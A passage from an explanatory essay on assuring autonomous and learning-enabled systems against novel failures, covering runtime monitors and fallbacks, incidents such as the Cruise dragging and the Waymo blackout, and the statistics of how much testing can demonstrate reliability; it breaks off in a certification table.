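The standards body ASTM turned the idea into requirements, mainly for drones, in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard uses two boundaries. The monitor switches to the backup when the aircraft crosses the inner one, and crossing the outer one counts as a failure. Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres and its monitor switches at 110. If a bad command takes the drone to 112 metres, the backup may bring it down and return control, or hold it at 115 metres, which is still safe. If the drone reaches 121 metres, the runtime assurance has failed.

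The designer also has to work out the system's coverage, which ASTM defines as the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one backup can deal with it. If a drone's backup is a parachute that needs 30 metres to open, the drone has no coverage below 30 metres, however good its monitor is. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, say that designers must either fill such a gap with another monitor or backup or forbid operation there.

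Coverage maps are weak against novel failures because designers choose which dimensions to map, such as speed or sensor range. A drone may be within its limits for altitude, speed and wind while ice builds up on its propellers. If nobody included ice as a dimension, the map will not show it as a gap.

The standard shifts the need for proof from the primary controller to simpler components. If a failure of the primary controller could be catastrophic, the monitor and backup have to meet the strict requirements that would otherwise apply to the controller. They also need trustworthy data, so the standard requires a component that checks readings against each other and against known physics. Such a check might have caught the stuck water gauges in the nuclear experiment. The false sensor readings on the two 737 MAX flights show the danger of an automatic safety function without this kind of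 check.

ASTM also asks designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching back and forth. In some aircraft, the backup may be a person. Runtime assurance for newer AI systems has kept the same basic form. For example, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex loop because work before deployment cannot guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

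### A fault in the brakes

A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the physics behind it. Suppose that a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), that its backup takes half a second to act, and that it can then brake at 5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

A monitor that starts braking 50 metres before an obstacle will always stop the car in time, whatever the primary controller was trying to do. Now suppose that an unknown fault, such as a reaction between the brake fluid and a new seal, weakens the brakes:

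| Actual braking | Distance during delay | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 3 m/s² | 10 m | 67 m | 77 m |
| 2 m/s² | 10 m | 100 m | 110 m |

Braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 77 metres to stop. The monitor still triggers at 50 metres and the backup still brakes as hard as it can, but the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 metres per second (46 km/h). The proof was correct, but it assumed working brakes. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

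They also describe the usual remedy, proving safety for a range of possible behaviour instead of a single value. If the designers assume that braking could be as weak as 3 metres per second squared, the monitor will trigger at 77 metres and the car will stop in time. But it will then brake for many obstacles that a car with normal brakes could safely approach, and a fault that reduces braking to 2 metres per second squared will still cause a collision. Any such range has a limit, and a fault of unknown type may fall outside it.

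Measuring the brakes during each trip would help more. If the car measured a maximum deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared, it could slow to about 15.9 metres per second, the highest speed at which it can still stop within 50 metres. This works for a fault that is present when the car tests its brakes. If the fault first appears during an emergency stop, the car will detect it when it is already too close to stop in time.

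### Monitors with statistical guarantees

A monitor can also look for evidence that the machine no longer behaves as its safety proof assumed. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this without a model of the machine or a list of its possible faults.

A barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state of a machine a non-negative number. B must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average it must not rise as the machine operates. If these conditions hold, the chance that the machine ever becomes unsafe is at most the value of B at the start. If B is 0.02 when a robot starts, the robot has at least a 98% chance of staying safe.

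Engineers increasingly train a neural network to produce B from data, so the certificate can be wrong from the start or become wrong when the machine changes. B can also rise by chance, so a single rise is not evidence of either problem. Running an ordinary statistical test after every step would raise too many false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, 100 independent tests would have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one.

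Cao and colleagues solve this problem with a method that resembles betting. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that B will rise. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the changes in B, and λ₀, λ₁ and so on are the sizes of the bets, its money after t steps is

M = (1 + λ₀δ₁) × (1 + λ₁δ₂) × … × (1 + λₜ₋₁δₜ)

While the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so neither does M. The chance that M ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for the whole run, however often it checks. For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is 1/α.

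In the simplest version of the method, M is B divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.02, M reaches the alarm threshold of 20 when B reaches 0.4, well short of 1. But if B starts at 0.1, a steady rise to 1 brings M only to 10, and the robot can become unsafe without an alarm. This is consistent with the certificate, which allowed a 10% chance that the robot would become unsafe. Cao and colleagues use a more flexible version that stops betting when B has recently been falling, so M shrinks less before a later rise.

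The researchers tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a large model that turns images and instructions into movements. The arm had three tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and the researchers introduced six faults. Some rotated the arm's commands, so it moved in the wrong direction, and others pushed its hand with a constant force. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints. Of 180 runs with a fault, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 without the monitor and in 19 with it. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault.

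The researchers had lowered the threshold early in each run to get faster alarms, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. Some faults were too fast for either threshold. A strong push could take the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up for an alarm.

This is encouraging evidence about unlisted faults, because nothing in the monitor was specific to rotated commands or pushes. But the guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed dangers. The monitor tests whether the certificate still holds and does not predict when the arm will become unsafe. Stopping the arm also did not repair anything. The arm completed its task in 12 of the faulty runs without the monitor and in 10 with it. After the researchers used the recorded runs to correct the arm's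 movements, it completed its task in 101 runs and left the workspace once, but these faults were no longer new by then.

### Language models that choose a fallback

A locked arm is usually safe, but other machines need different fallbacks in different situations. If a delivery drone finds another drone on its landing pad, it could land elsewhere or hover. A language model may have enough general knowledge to choose sensibly, but it may take several seconds to answer, and by then some options may no longer be available.

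Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, deal with the delay by using two models. A small, fast one compares a description of the current scene with descriptions from earlier, uneventful flights. If the scene is unlike any of them, it alerts a larger model, which chooses whether to continue or switch to one of the prepared fallbacks. In the meantime, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every fallback, which usually means slowing down.

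The drone will provably reach the chosen fallback if it moves as its model predicts and the answer arrives within a known time. It did so in all 500 simulated scenarios. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of them, and one that looked for a way out only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

The 100% figure measures whether the drone reached the place the language model had picked, not whether the model chose well. In a separate test with an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones. Today's models would probably do better. The simulation also allowed the model only 1.5 seconds, but in the team's own measurements GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At its average simulated speed of 2.5 metres per second, the drone would travel 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4.

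A later design, described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), does the slow reasoning in advance. During normal flight, a vision model looks for places to land. Another model lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". When an alarm sounds, the drone only has to compare its surroundings with that list and plan a route, which took about 1.3 seconds on its own hardware.

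The list is short, but it can cover situations that nobody described beforehand. After a walking robot had seen ladders and other safe objects in a room under construction, the system recognised a person on a ladder as a hazard. With the best choice of text-comparison model, it classified scenes with a balanced accuracy of 90% (the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe scenes). But the model that did best on simulated boat scenes, with 97%, scored 73% in the real room. Engineers preparing for an unfamiliar setting would not know which model to choose.

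Ganai and colleagues also note that people still write the general fallback strategies, such as landing on an empty flat roof, and that the system isn't designed for a robot that is already failing. The system helps when the surroundings are new but the robot works. If a motor has lost power, the robot may be unable to follow the planned route to the roof, just as the car with weak brakes could not stop in 50 metres.

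Ships have more time, and a person can often take over. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a vision-language model chooses from numbered manoeuvres drawn on a camera image, where 0 means holding position. The model is used only after a separate monitor raises an alarm, so it can't respond to a hazard the monitor misses. The operator can override any choice with a joystick.

A crude fallback can work as well as a sophisticated one. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) found that a scripted retreat, in which the robot backs away and tries again, produced the same gain as a learned method of correcting the robot's mistakes. If the retreat works as well, it has the advantage of being much easier to check.

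### Pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise told US regulators in its recall report that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many minor collisions, because a car that stays in its lane may cause another crash. In this case, the car was already in the safest available position, and pulling over was dangerous.

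A monitor based on distance and speed would probably not have helped, because the car was moving slowly and had room to pull over, so it was safe by those measures. The crucial fact was that a person might be under the car, and the choice of fallback depended on the same faulty understanding of the collision that made a fallback necessary.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. That change deals with a failure that is already known. A more general rule would let a car move after a collision only if it has positive evidence that the space around and beneath it is clear. A driver who was unsure could get out and look. A driverless car could stay still until a remote worker had checked its cameras, although waiting on a busy road is also risky.

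### Waiting for help in a blackout

Calling a person works well if someone answers promptly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

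A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and ten remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute, so the workers can answer 600 requests an hour. If each car normally asks for help once every four hours, they receive 200 requests an hour and can answer most of them at once. Now suppose every car needs help after each ten minutes of driving. With 800 cars sharing 600 answers an hour, each car gets one every 80 minutes. It spends ten of those minutes driving, one being helped and 69 waiting.

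A dark traffic light is one of the most familiar faults on the road. This failure was hard because the same fault affected so many cars at once, which a test of one car at one dark junction would not have revealed. In Sinha and colleagues' proof, the drone is safe only if its adviser answers within a known time. A remote worker also takes time to answer, and the blackout made that delay much longer for the whole fleet.

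Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively, which should reduce requests for remote help in the next blackout. That information might not help after an earthquake, when thousands of cars might meet blocked roads that do require human judgement, possibly while the phone network is failing too. A fleet that relies on remote help therefore needs a second fallback for when nobody answers. For example, a car could leave the junction and park at the first clear kerb, because stopping where it is could obstruct a fire engine.

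### Landing without knowing the cause

Also on 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Garmin's Autoland took control, chose an airport near Denver, warned air traffic control by radio and landed the aircraft safely. It was the system's first use in a real emergency. Autoland relies on conventional programming and does not learn from data.

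Autoland's radio message reported that the pilot was incapacitated, but both pilots were conscious and had put on oxygen masks. According to the aircraft's operator, they chose to leave Autoland on because of the mountains, the icing conditions and the unexplained loss of pressure. Landing soon at a suitable airport was the right response even though the system had misdiagnosed the problem and the pilots did not know its cause.

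Autoland differs from the software in the Cruise accident mainly because it has essentially one fallback, which suits a medical emergency, a loss of pressure and many other failures. Cruise's software had to choose between two fallbacks, and a wrong diagnosis led it to the harmful one. Autoland's approach resembles the functional recovery procedure in nuclear plants. When a fault is unknown, a fallback that works for many causes is more useful than several that each need the right diagnosis.

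One success is weak evidence of how often Autoland would succeed, and this failure left the engines and controls working. An aircraft that could no longer climb or turn in the way its software was designed for would have been a much harder test. The crew of Qantas flight 32 had to rework the landing calculation for a badly damaged aircraft, and US Airways flight 1549 had no runway within reach. The two King Air pilots could also have taken over if Autoland had made a mistake, so the flight did not show what would have happened with nobody able to intervene.

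### Safe mode in space

Spacecraft have a fallback called safe mode, in which a craft typically switches off equipment it does not need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. It can often wait for days, because an orbit needs no minute-to-minute steering. Deep Space 1 could likewise wait while engineers traced the Remote Agent bug.

Safe mode still needs power and some way to point the craft, so a fault in either can make waiting unsafe. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, argues that communication delays and time-critical decisions make purely manual control inadequate for many future missions. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions, but this delay matters little for an orbiter that can wait until the next day.

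The delay in getting help from Earth matters a great deal when a spacecraft has to act at a particular moment. A probe arriving at a planet must fire its engine to enter orbit, and if it switches to safe mode during the burn, it may fly past. A Mars lander takes about seven minutes to pass through the atmosphere and reach the ground. Even with Mars at its closest, a call for help and the reply would take about six minutes, not including the time people on Earth would need to diagnose the problem.

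## What testing can and cannot show about unseen failures

Engineers can't help a Mars lander during its seven-minute descent, so they need evidence before launch that it can handle problems alone. The most direct evidence is a long series of tests without a failure. Its strength depends on the number of tests and how closely they resemble the conditions the lander will face.

### The zero-failure bound

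Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and that the result of one test tells us nothing about the next. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system with a 5% failure rate has a 60% chance of passing all of ten tests, so ten passes are weak evidence that a system's failure rate is below 5%. The same system has only a 4.8% chance of passing all of 59 tests. After 59 passes, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

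The highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean tests is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when n is large

p ≈ 3 / n

| Reliability to be shown | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

For a machine that runs continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of individual tests. To show a rate of at most one failure in a billion hours, they would have to run the machine for about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure.

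A 95% confidence level means that a system less reliable than the required level would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough. Good systems can also fail the test. A system that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a tenth of the failure rate that 99.9% reliability allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests. After a single failure, the total number of tests needed rises from 2,995 to about 4,700.

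### Software that must almost never fail

Two papers published in 1993 showed that the most critical software would need far more testing than engineers can do. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

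Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs one by one and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 corrections would be enough, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Experiments can reveal this dependence in fairly unreliable programs,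 but can't rule it out in very reliable ones because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written by teams that never speak to each other tend to fail on the same ones. Similarly, 15 of the 18 language models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed on the same version of a puzzle. If a second model checks a repair agent's work, engineers therefore cannot simply multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

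Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after watching a system run for t hours without a failure. The chance that it runs for another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. An observer can give it a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours only after seeing it run for a billion hours without failure.

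A good development process adds less confidence than its users might hope. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of its first ten projects, the same kind of calculation gives the next project an 11 in 12 (92%) chance of success. That is useful, but far from the certainty that a billion-hour claim needs. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

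### How many miles are enough?

Road deaths are more frequent than the failures that Butler and Finelli considered, but still rare. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, used the zero-failure bound to show that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate no higher than that. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

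Driving 275 million miles no longer looks impossible. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026). At that rate, the fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months.

This does not settle how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees with the RAND conclusion but points out that it assumes the vehicle and its pattern of use stay the same, whereas Waymo has updated its software and entered new cities.

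For more common outcomes, the evidence is strong. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. In three cities, the cars had no such crash at all, which allows a direct use of the bound:

| City | Million miles | Highest plausible rate for Waymo | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
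| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The rates are crashes per million miles. The clean record in Los Angeles shows that the cars do much better there than human drivers, and the one in Austin shows only that they do better. The one in Atlanta shows neither, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same result.

These figures apply to the places where Waymo operates, and its cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Crash rates can't be calculated for most other companies because US rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

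### Thirty thousand novel failures

The same arithmetic applies to novel failures. Suppose a machine meets one every 100,000 hours, and its designers allow one catastrophe in a billion hours. It will meet 10,000 novel failures in those billion hours, so it may mishandle at most one in 10,000. By the zero-failure bound, showing this takes about 30,000 independent novel failures, all handled correctly. If the machine mishandles one during testing, it takes about 47,000.

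Waiting for 30,000 novel failures to happen would take 3 billion hours, as long as testing the whole machine for catastrophes. Testing novel failures separately saves time only if engineers can produce them faster than they occur on their own.

The requirement is less severe if most mistakes do no serious harm. If only one mishandled failure in 100 leads to a catastrophe, the machine may mishandle 1% of novel failures, and 299 test cases without a mistake are enough. But engineers would then need evidence for the one-in-100 figure, and they know least about the consequences of novel failures.

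Each case must also be independent. A team could run 300 faults 100 times each and report 30,000 successes. But if the system either always or never handles a given fault, the team has tested only 300 cases, and an error rate of 1% remains plausible. Even a perfect score on SREGym's 13 new problems would leave an error rate of 20% plausible, however many times an agent repeated them.

Showing that an AI system is as reliable as people takes far fewer cases than showing that it almost never fails. The Korean nuclear crews made a diagnostic error in 14% of simulated emergencies, and 20 cases without an error would be enough to show that a system errs less often. But those emergencies had been foreseen, so the crews' error rate on novel failures could be much higher. A fair test would give people and the system the same cases. If people mishandled 14% of them and the system 5%, each would have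 to handle roughly 160 cases for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

### When operation differs from the test

All these calculations assume that the cases seen in testing and in operation come from the same distribution. If they don't, the system's error rate can change even when the system stays the same.

A simple bound shows by how much. The total variation distance between two settings is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of situations. The situations that the system gets wrong form one such set, so

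error rate in operation ≤ error rate in the test + distance

Suppose that a diagnosis program meets three kinds of fault, in different proportions in the test and in operation:

| Fault | Share of test | Share in operation | Program's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 80% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Wrong setting | 15% | 20% | 1% |
| Hardware | 5% | 20% | 9% |

The program's overall error rate in the test is 1%. Software faults are 20 percentage points less common in operation than in the test, and the other two kinds together are 20 points more common, so the distance between the two mixes of faults is 20%. Adding this distance to the test error rate gives an upper bound of 21% on the error rate in operation.

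Engineers can find the actual error rate, 2.3%, by weighting the error rate for each kind of fault by that kind's share of faults in operation. This works if the hardware faults in the test are typical of those in operation. Engineers can't include a kind of fault that the test left out, because they have no error rate for it.

If no situation in operation could have appeared in the test, the distance is 100%. For a program with a 1% error rate in the test, the upper bound on the error rate in operation is then 101%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. This is the case for faults of unknown type. The program may still handle them well, for example because a new coolant leak obeys the same physics as an old one, but engineers would have to justify that belief from knowledge of the machine and the program, not from the test score.

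Learning theorists have finer bounds that count only the differences a given family of models could detect. But these bounds add the error of the best single model for both testing and operation, which nobody can measure without labeled cases from operation. The simple bound is also hard to use for a strict target. To support an error rate of one in 10,000, the distance would have to be below one in 10,000, and checking that would take a large sample of novel failures, which engineers don't have.

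The problem is older than machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to predict its reliability at a new site by measuring how demanding each site was.

### Estimating what has not happened yet

Past incidents can show how often new kinds of failure are likely to occur, though not what they will be. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the method while breaking codes in the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next case will be of an unseen type as

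number of types seen exactly once / number of cases

Suppose an operator has records of 10,000 incidents, and 300 types of failure each appear only once. The estimated chance that the next incident is of a new type is 300/10,000, or 3%.

This works because an incident that is the only one of its type in the records would have been new to someone who had seen the other 9,999. That is true of 300 of the 10,000 incidents, or 3%. If incidents occur every 3,000 hours, a 3% share means one novel failure every 100,000 hours, the rate in the earlier example.

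The Good–Turing estimate requires future incidents to come from the same process as past ones, so it may be wrong after a redesign. It also depends on how engineers define a type. If they file all 300 unique incidents under "network trouble", the estimate falls to zero even though the system has not changed. The estimate measures only how often unseen types occur, so the unseen 3% could all be trivial faults or could include one that destroys the machine.

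Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that rare events are the central difficulty. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he compares the problem to studying a million lottery tickets to learn what the lottery pays. The sample will probably contain no prize of $1 million or more, although those prizes are why people play. Severe crashes are likewise rare per mile but important.

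If there were only a few kinds of rare event, engineers could correct them one by one. Koopman expects a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of kinds that are each very unlikely but together common enough to matter. A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. In both cases below, 1% of trips include a surprise, and engineers cure each kind permanently after it first appears:

| | Few kinds | Heavy tail |
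|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| Chance of each kind per trip | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Trips with a surprise at the start | 1% | 1% |
| After 1 million trips | Practically 0% | 0.90% |
| After 10 million trips | Practically 0% | 0.37% |

The Good–Turing estimate can tell these two cases apart. In the heavy-tailed case, if engineers record surprises without fixing them, about 10,000 occur in the first million trips, and about 9,000 of those are of kinds seen only once. The estimate correctly gives the next surprise a 90% chance of being of a new kind.

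Some evidence suggests that software has such a tail of rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation. Koopman adds that a situation may be new even if everything in it is familiar. A car should stop and then go if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the post of a stop sign, but if a road worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round.

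Attempts to correct a known fault may also fail. Koopman cites a *Wired* report about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. The calculation above assumes that every fix works immediately, so it is optimistic.

Koopman expects it to take at least a decade before self-driving cars can handle enough rare events without human help, if they ever can. Waymo's record is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. Over 271 million miles, its cars' rate of serious crashes was far below the human rate, even though the count includes any crashes caused by rare events. But Waymo's cars can call a remote worker for help, and their record provides little evidence about events that happen once in a billion miles or affect a whole fleet at once.

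### Starting with some confidence

One reply to these enormous numbers is that engineers usually know something about a system before they test it as a whole, because they have checked the design, tested the parts and built in backups. Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify so much detail. When a test produces no failures, the result can be determined by probabilities that the engineers had no good reason to choose.

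Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require only a confidence θ that the system meets a demanding goal, a failure rate of at most ε. Many sets of detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. To reach a confidence of c that the failure rate is below a looser limit p, the system then needs approximately this many clean trials:

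n = ln[c / (1 − c) × (1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND question, with a goal of cars 100 times safer than human drivers. The table adds a middle case and applies the same formula to novel failures, with a limit of one mistake in 10,000 and a goal of one in a million:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death | Novel failures without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
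| 10% | 476 million | 51,900 |
| 50% | 273 million | 29,700 |
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |
| Zero-failure bound | 275 million | 30,000 |

With 90% prior confidence, the evidence needed falls by three-quarters, but the clean trials only raise confidence from 90% to 95%. For a driverless car, the 90% might come from a simple backup system that engineers have verified by conventional means. It is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence that a program will mishandle at most one in a million faults of a kind nobody has thought of. Without such a justification, testing cannot practically establish the failure rates in the lower rows of the table.

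The method also shows how quickly evidence loses value when circumstances change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to support the claim there, and the company wants to make the same claim in a second city. If the company is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs about 19 million more clean miles. If it is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million. The same numbers apply to a new version of the software in the first city. A developer who moves a repair agent to a new language model every few months would have to repeat this calculation each time.

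In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them conservatively. A repair log that lists only "resolved" and "unresolved" could similarly hide whether an agent called for help or damaged the system.

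The assumption that test results are independent needs the same scrutiny. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may be related. They treat the chance of a failure immediately after another failure as a separate unknown. This accounts for runs of related failures in a sequence of tests, but it can't make up for kinds of failure that the sequence left out.

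### Producing failures on purpose

With fault injection, testers don't have to wait for failures to happen. If each trial takes half an hour, 100 test systems can complete 30,000 trials in just over six days. Butler and Finelli recognised that rarely used software is easier to test. By their calculation, a program that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, but one that receives an input once a day would need only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A program for handling novel failures rarely has to act, so it is also easier to test.

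Different kinds of fault are in short supply because someone has to write each kind before a tool can inject it, so the test covers only faults that people have imagined. Combining faults adds variety quickly, since 100 faults give 161,700 triples, and such a test can provide good evidence about new combinations of known faults. But the triples are all made from the same 100 faults, so a system's results on them will be related, and no triple contains an unknown kind of fault.

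Simulation can produce even more cases. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. Engineers can also make dangerous events more common in the simulator and correct for this afterwards. If they make a tyre burst 1,000 times as likely, they count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. This technique, called importance sampling, gives accurate estimates for very rare events with far fewer runs, provided that the simulator reproduces those events faithfully. It cannot account for events that the simulator leaves out.

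Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that this leaves doubt about the test equipment and the program that marks the results. If a system is claimed to fail in at most one repair in 10,000 but actually fails in one in 1,000, a test of 30,000 repairs can still show no failures if the marking program cannot detect them. Marking can be difficult even with full records. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a monitor makes a car brake, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the reconstruction depends on a model.

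Stress tests work well for many physical structures. A bridge that carries twice its maximum load will almost certainly carry a normal one, because strain increases smoothly with weight. Software has no comparable scale of difficulty, so a program can handle ten times its normal traffic and still crash on one oddly formatted date. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard stress tests of software mainly as a way to find bugs. For an AI system, a noisier picture or a longer log is a harder version of a familiar case, so success on it is little evidence that the system can diagnose a failure with an unfamiliar cause.

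### Tests that stay novel

A more promising design is to hold back whole families of faults. Engineers group faults by how they work, with families such as failing disks, clock errors and self-sustaining overloads. They develop the system without one family, test it on that family, and repeat this for each of the others. This measures how well the system handles a kind of fault that was left out of its development. Dividing the cases at random would not measure this, because it puts failing disks, for example, in both the training data and the test.

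The sample size is then the number of families, since cases within a family resemble one another. At 95% confidence, a system that handled every case in ten held-out families could still fail on up to 26% of families. To show 95% reliability across families at the same confidence level, it would have to handle 59 of them without a mistake, and the result would apply only to families like those the engineers had chosen.

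Withholding faults from a general-purpose model is also harder. A team can leave disk errors out of its own examples, but the model's original training data probably covered them. The test then measures whether the model can apply general knowledge without specific practice. That ability is useful, but handling a fault that no document describes would require more.

A novelty test becomes less novel soon after it is published. Its cases enter the training data of later models, and developers prepare their systems on similar cases even if the answers stay secret. Such preparation may explain part of the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. An old test can still show whether a system handles the faults in that test and whether a new version has become worse.

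Keeping the test cases secret helps, but repeated attempts still weaken the evidence that a pass provides. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a system, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and the assessor tests each version on 59 fresh cases. Any one version has only a 4.8% chance of passing every case, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 63%. The assessor therefore has to count every attempt and require more cases without a failure as the attempts add up.

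To test a system on unfamiliar faults, an assessor also needs a continuing supply of them. Several teams with different backgrounds could devise faults after the model's training has ended and keep them secret until the test. Recent incidents could add faults that no team would have invented, if operators agreed to withhold the reports until assessors had used them. However, this delay would also keep other operators from learning promptly about faults that their own machines may share.

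## What certification asks for in place of proof

Nobody could test aircraft software for a billion hours, so regulators rely mainly on engineers showing what each part is supposed to do and that it does so. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, engineers who are justifiably confident that a program has few or no faults can predict that it will rarely fail, and a feasible amount of testing then strengthens that prediction. This reasoning doesn't work for a trained model, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough to say that it has few or no faults.

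Regulators and standards bodies therefore mostly ask developers to define the conditions in which a system may operate, show that it performs well in them, and give it a way to detect when they no longer hold.

### How an aircraft system earns approval

Engineers begin with the harm that a failure could do. They list the ways each function could fail, grade each by its worst effect, and limit how often it may happen:

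| Worst effect | Highest acceptable rate | Software level |
|---|---|---|
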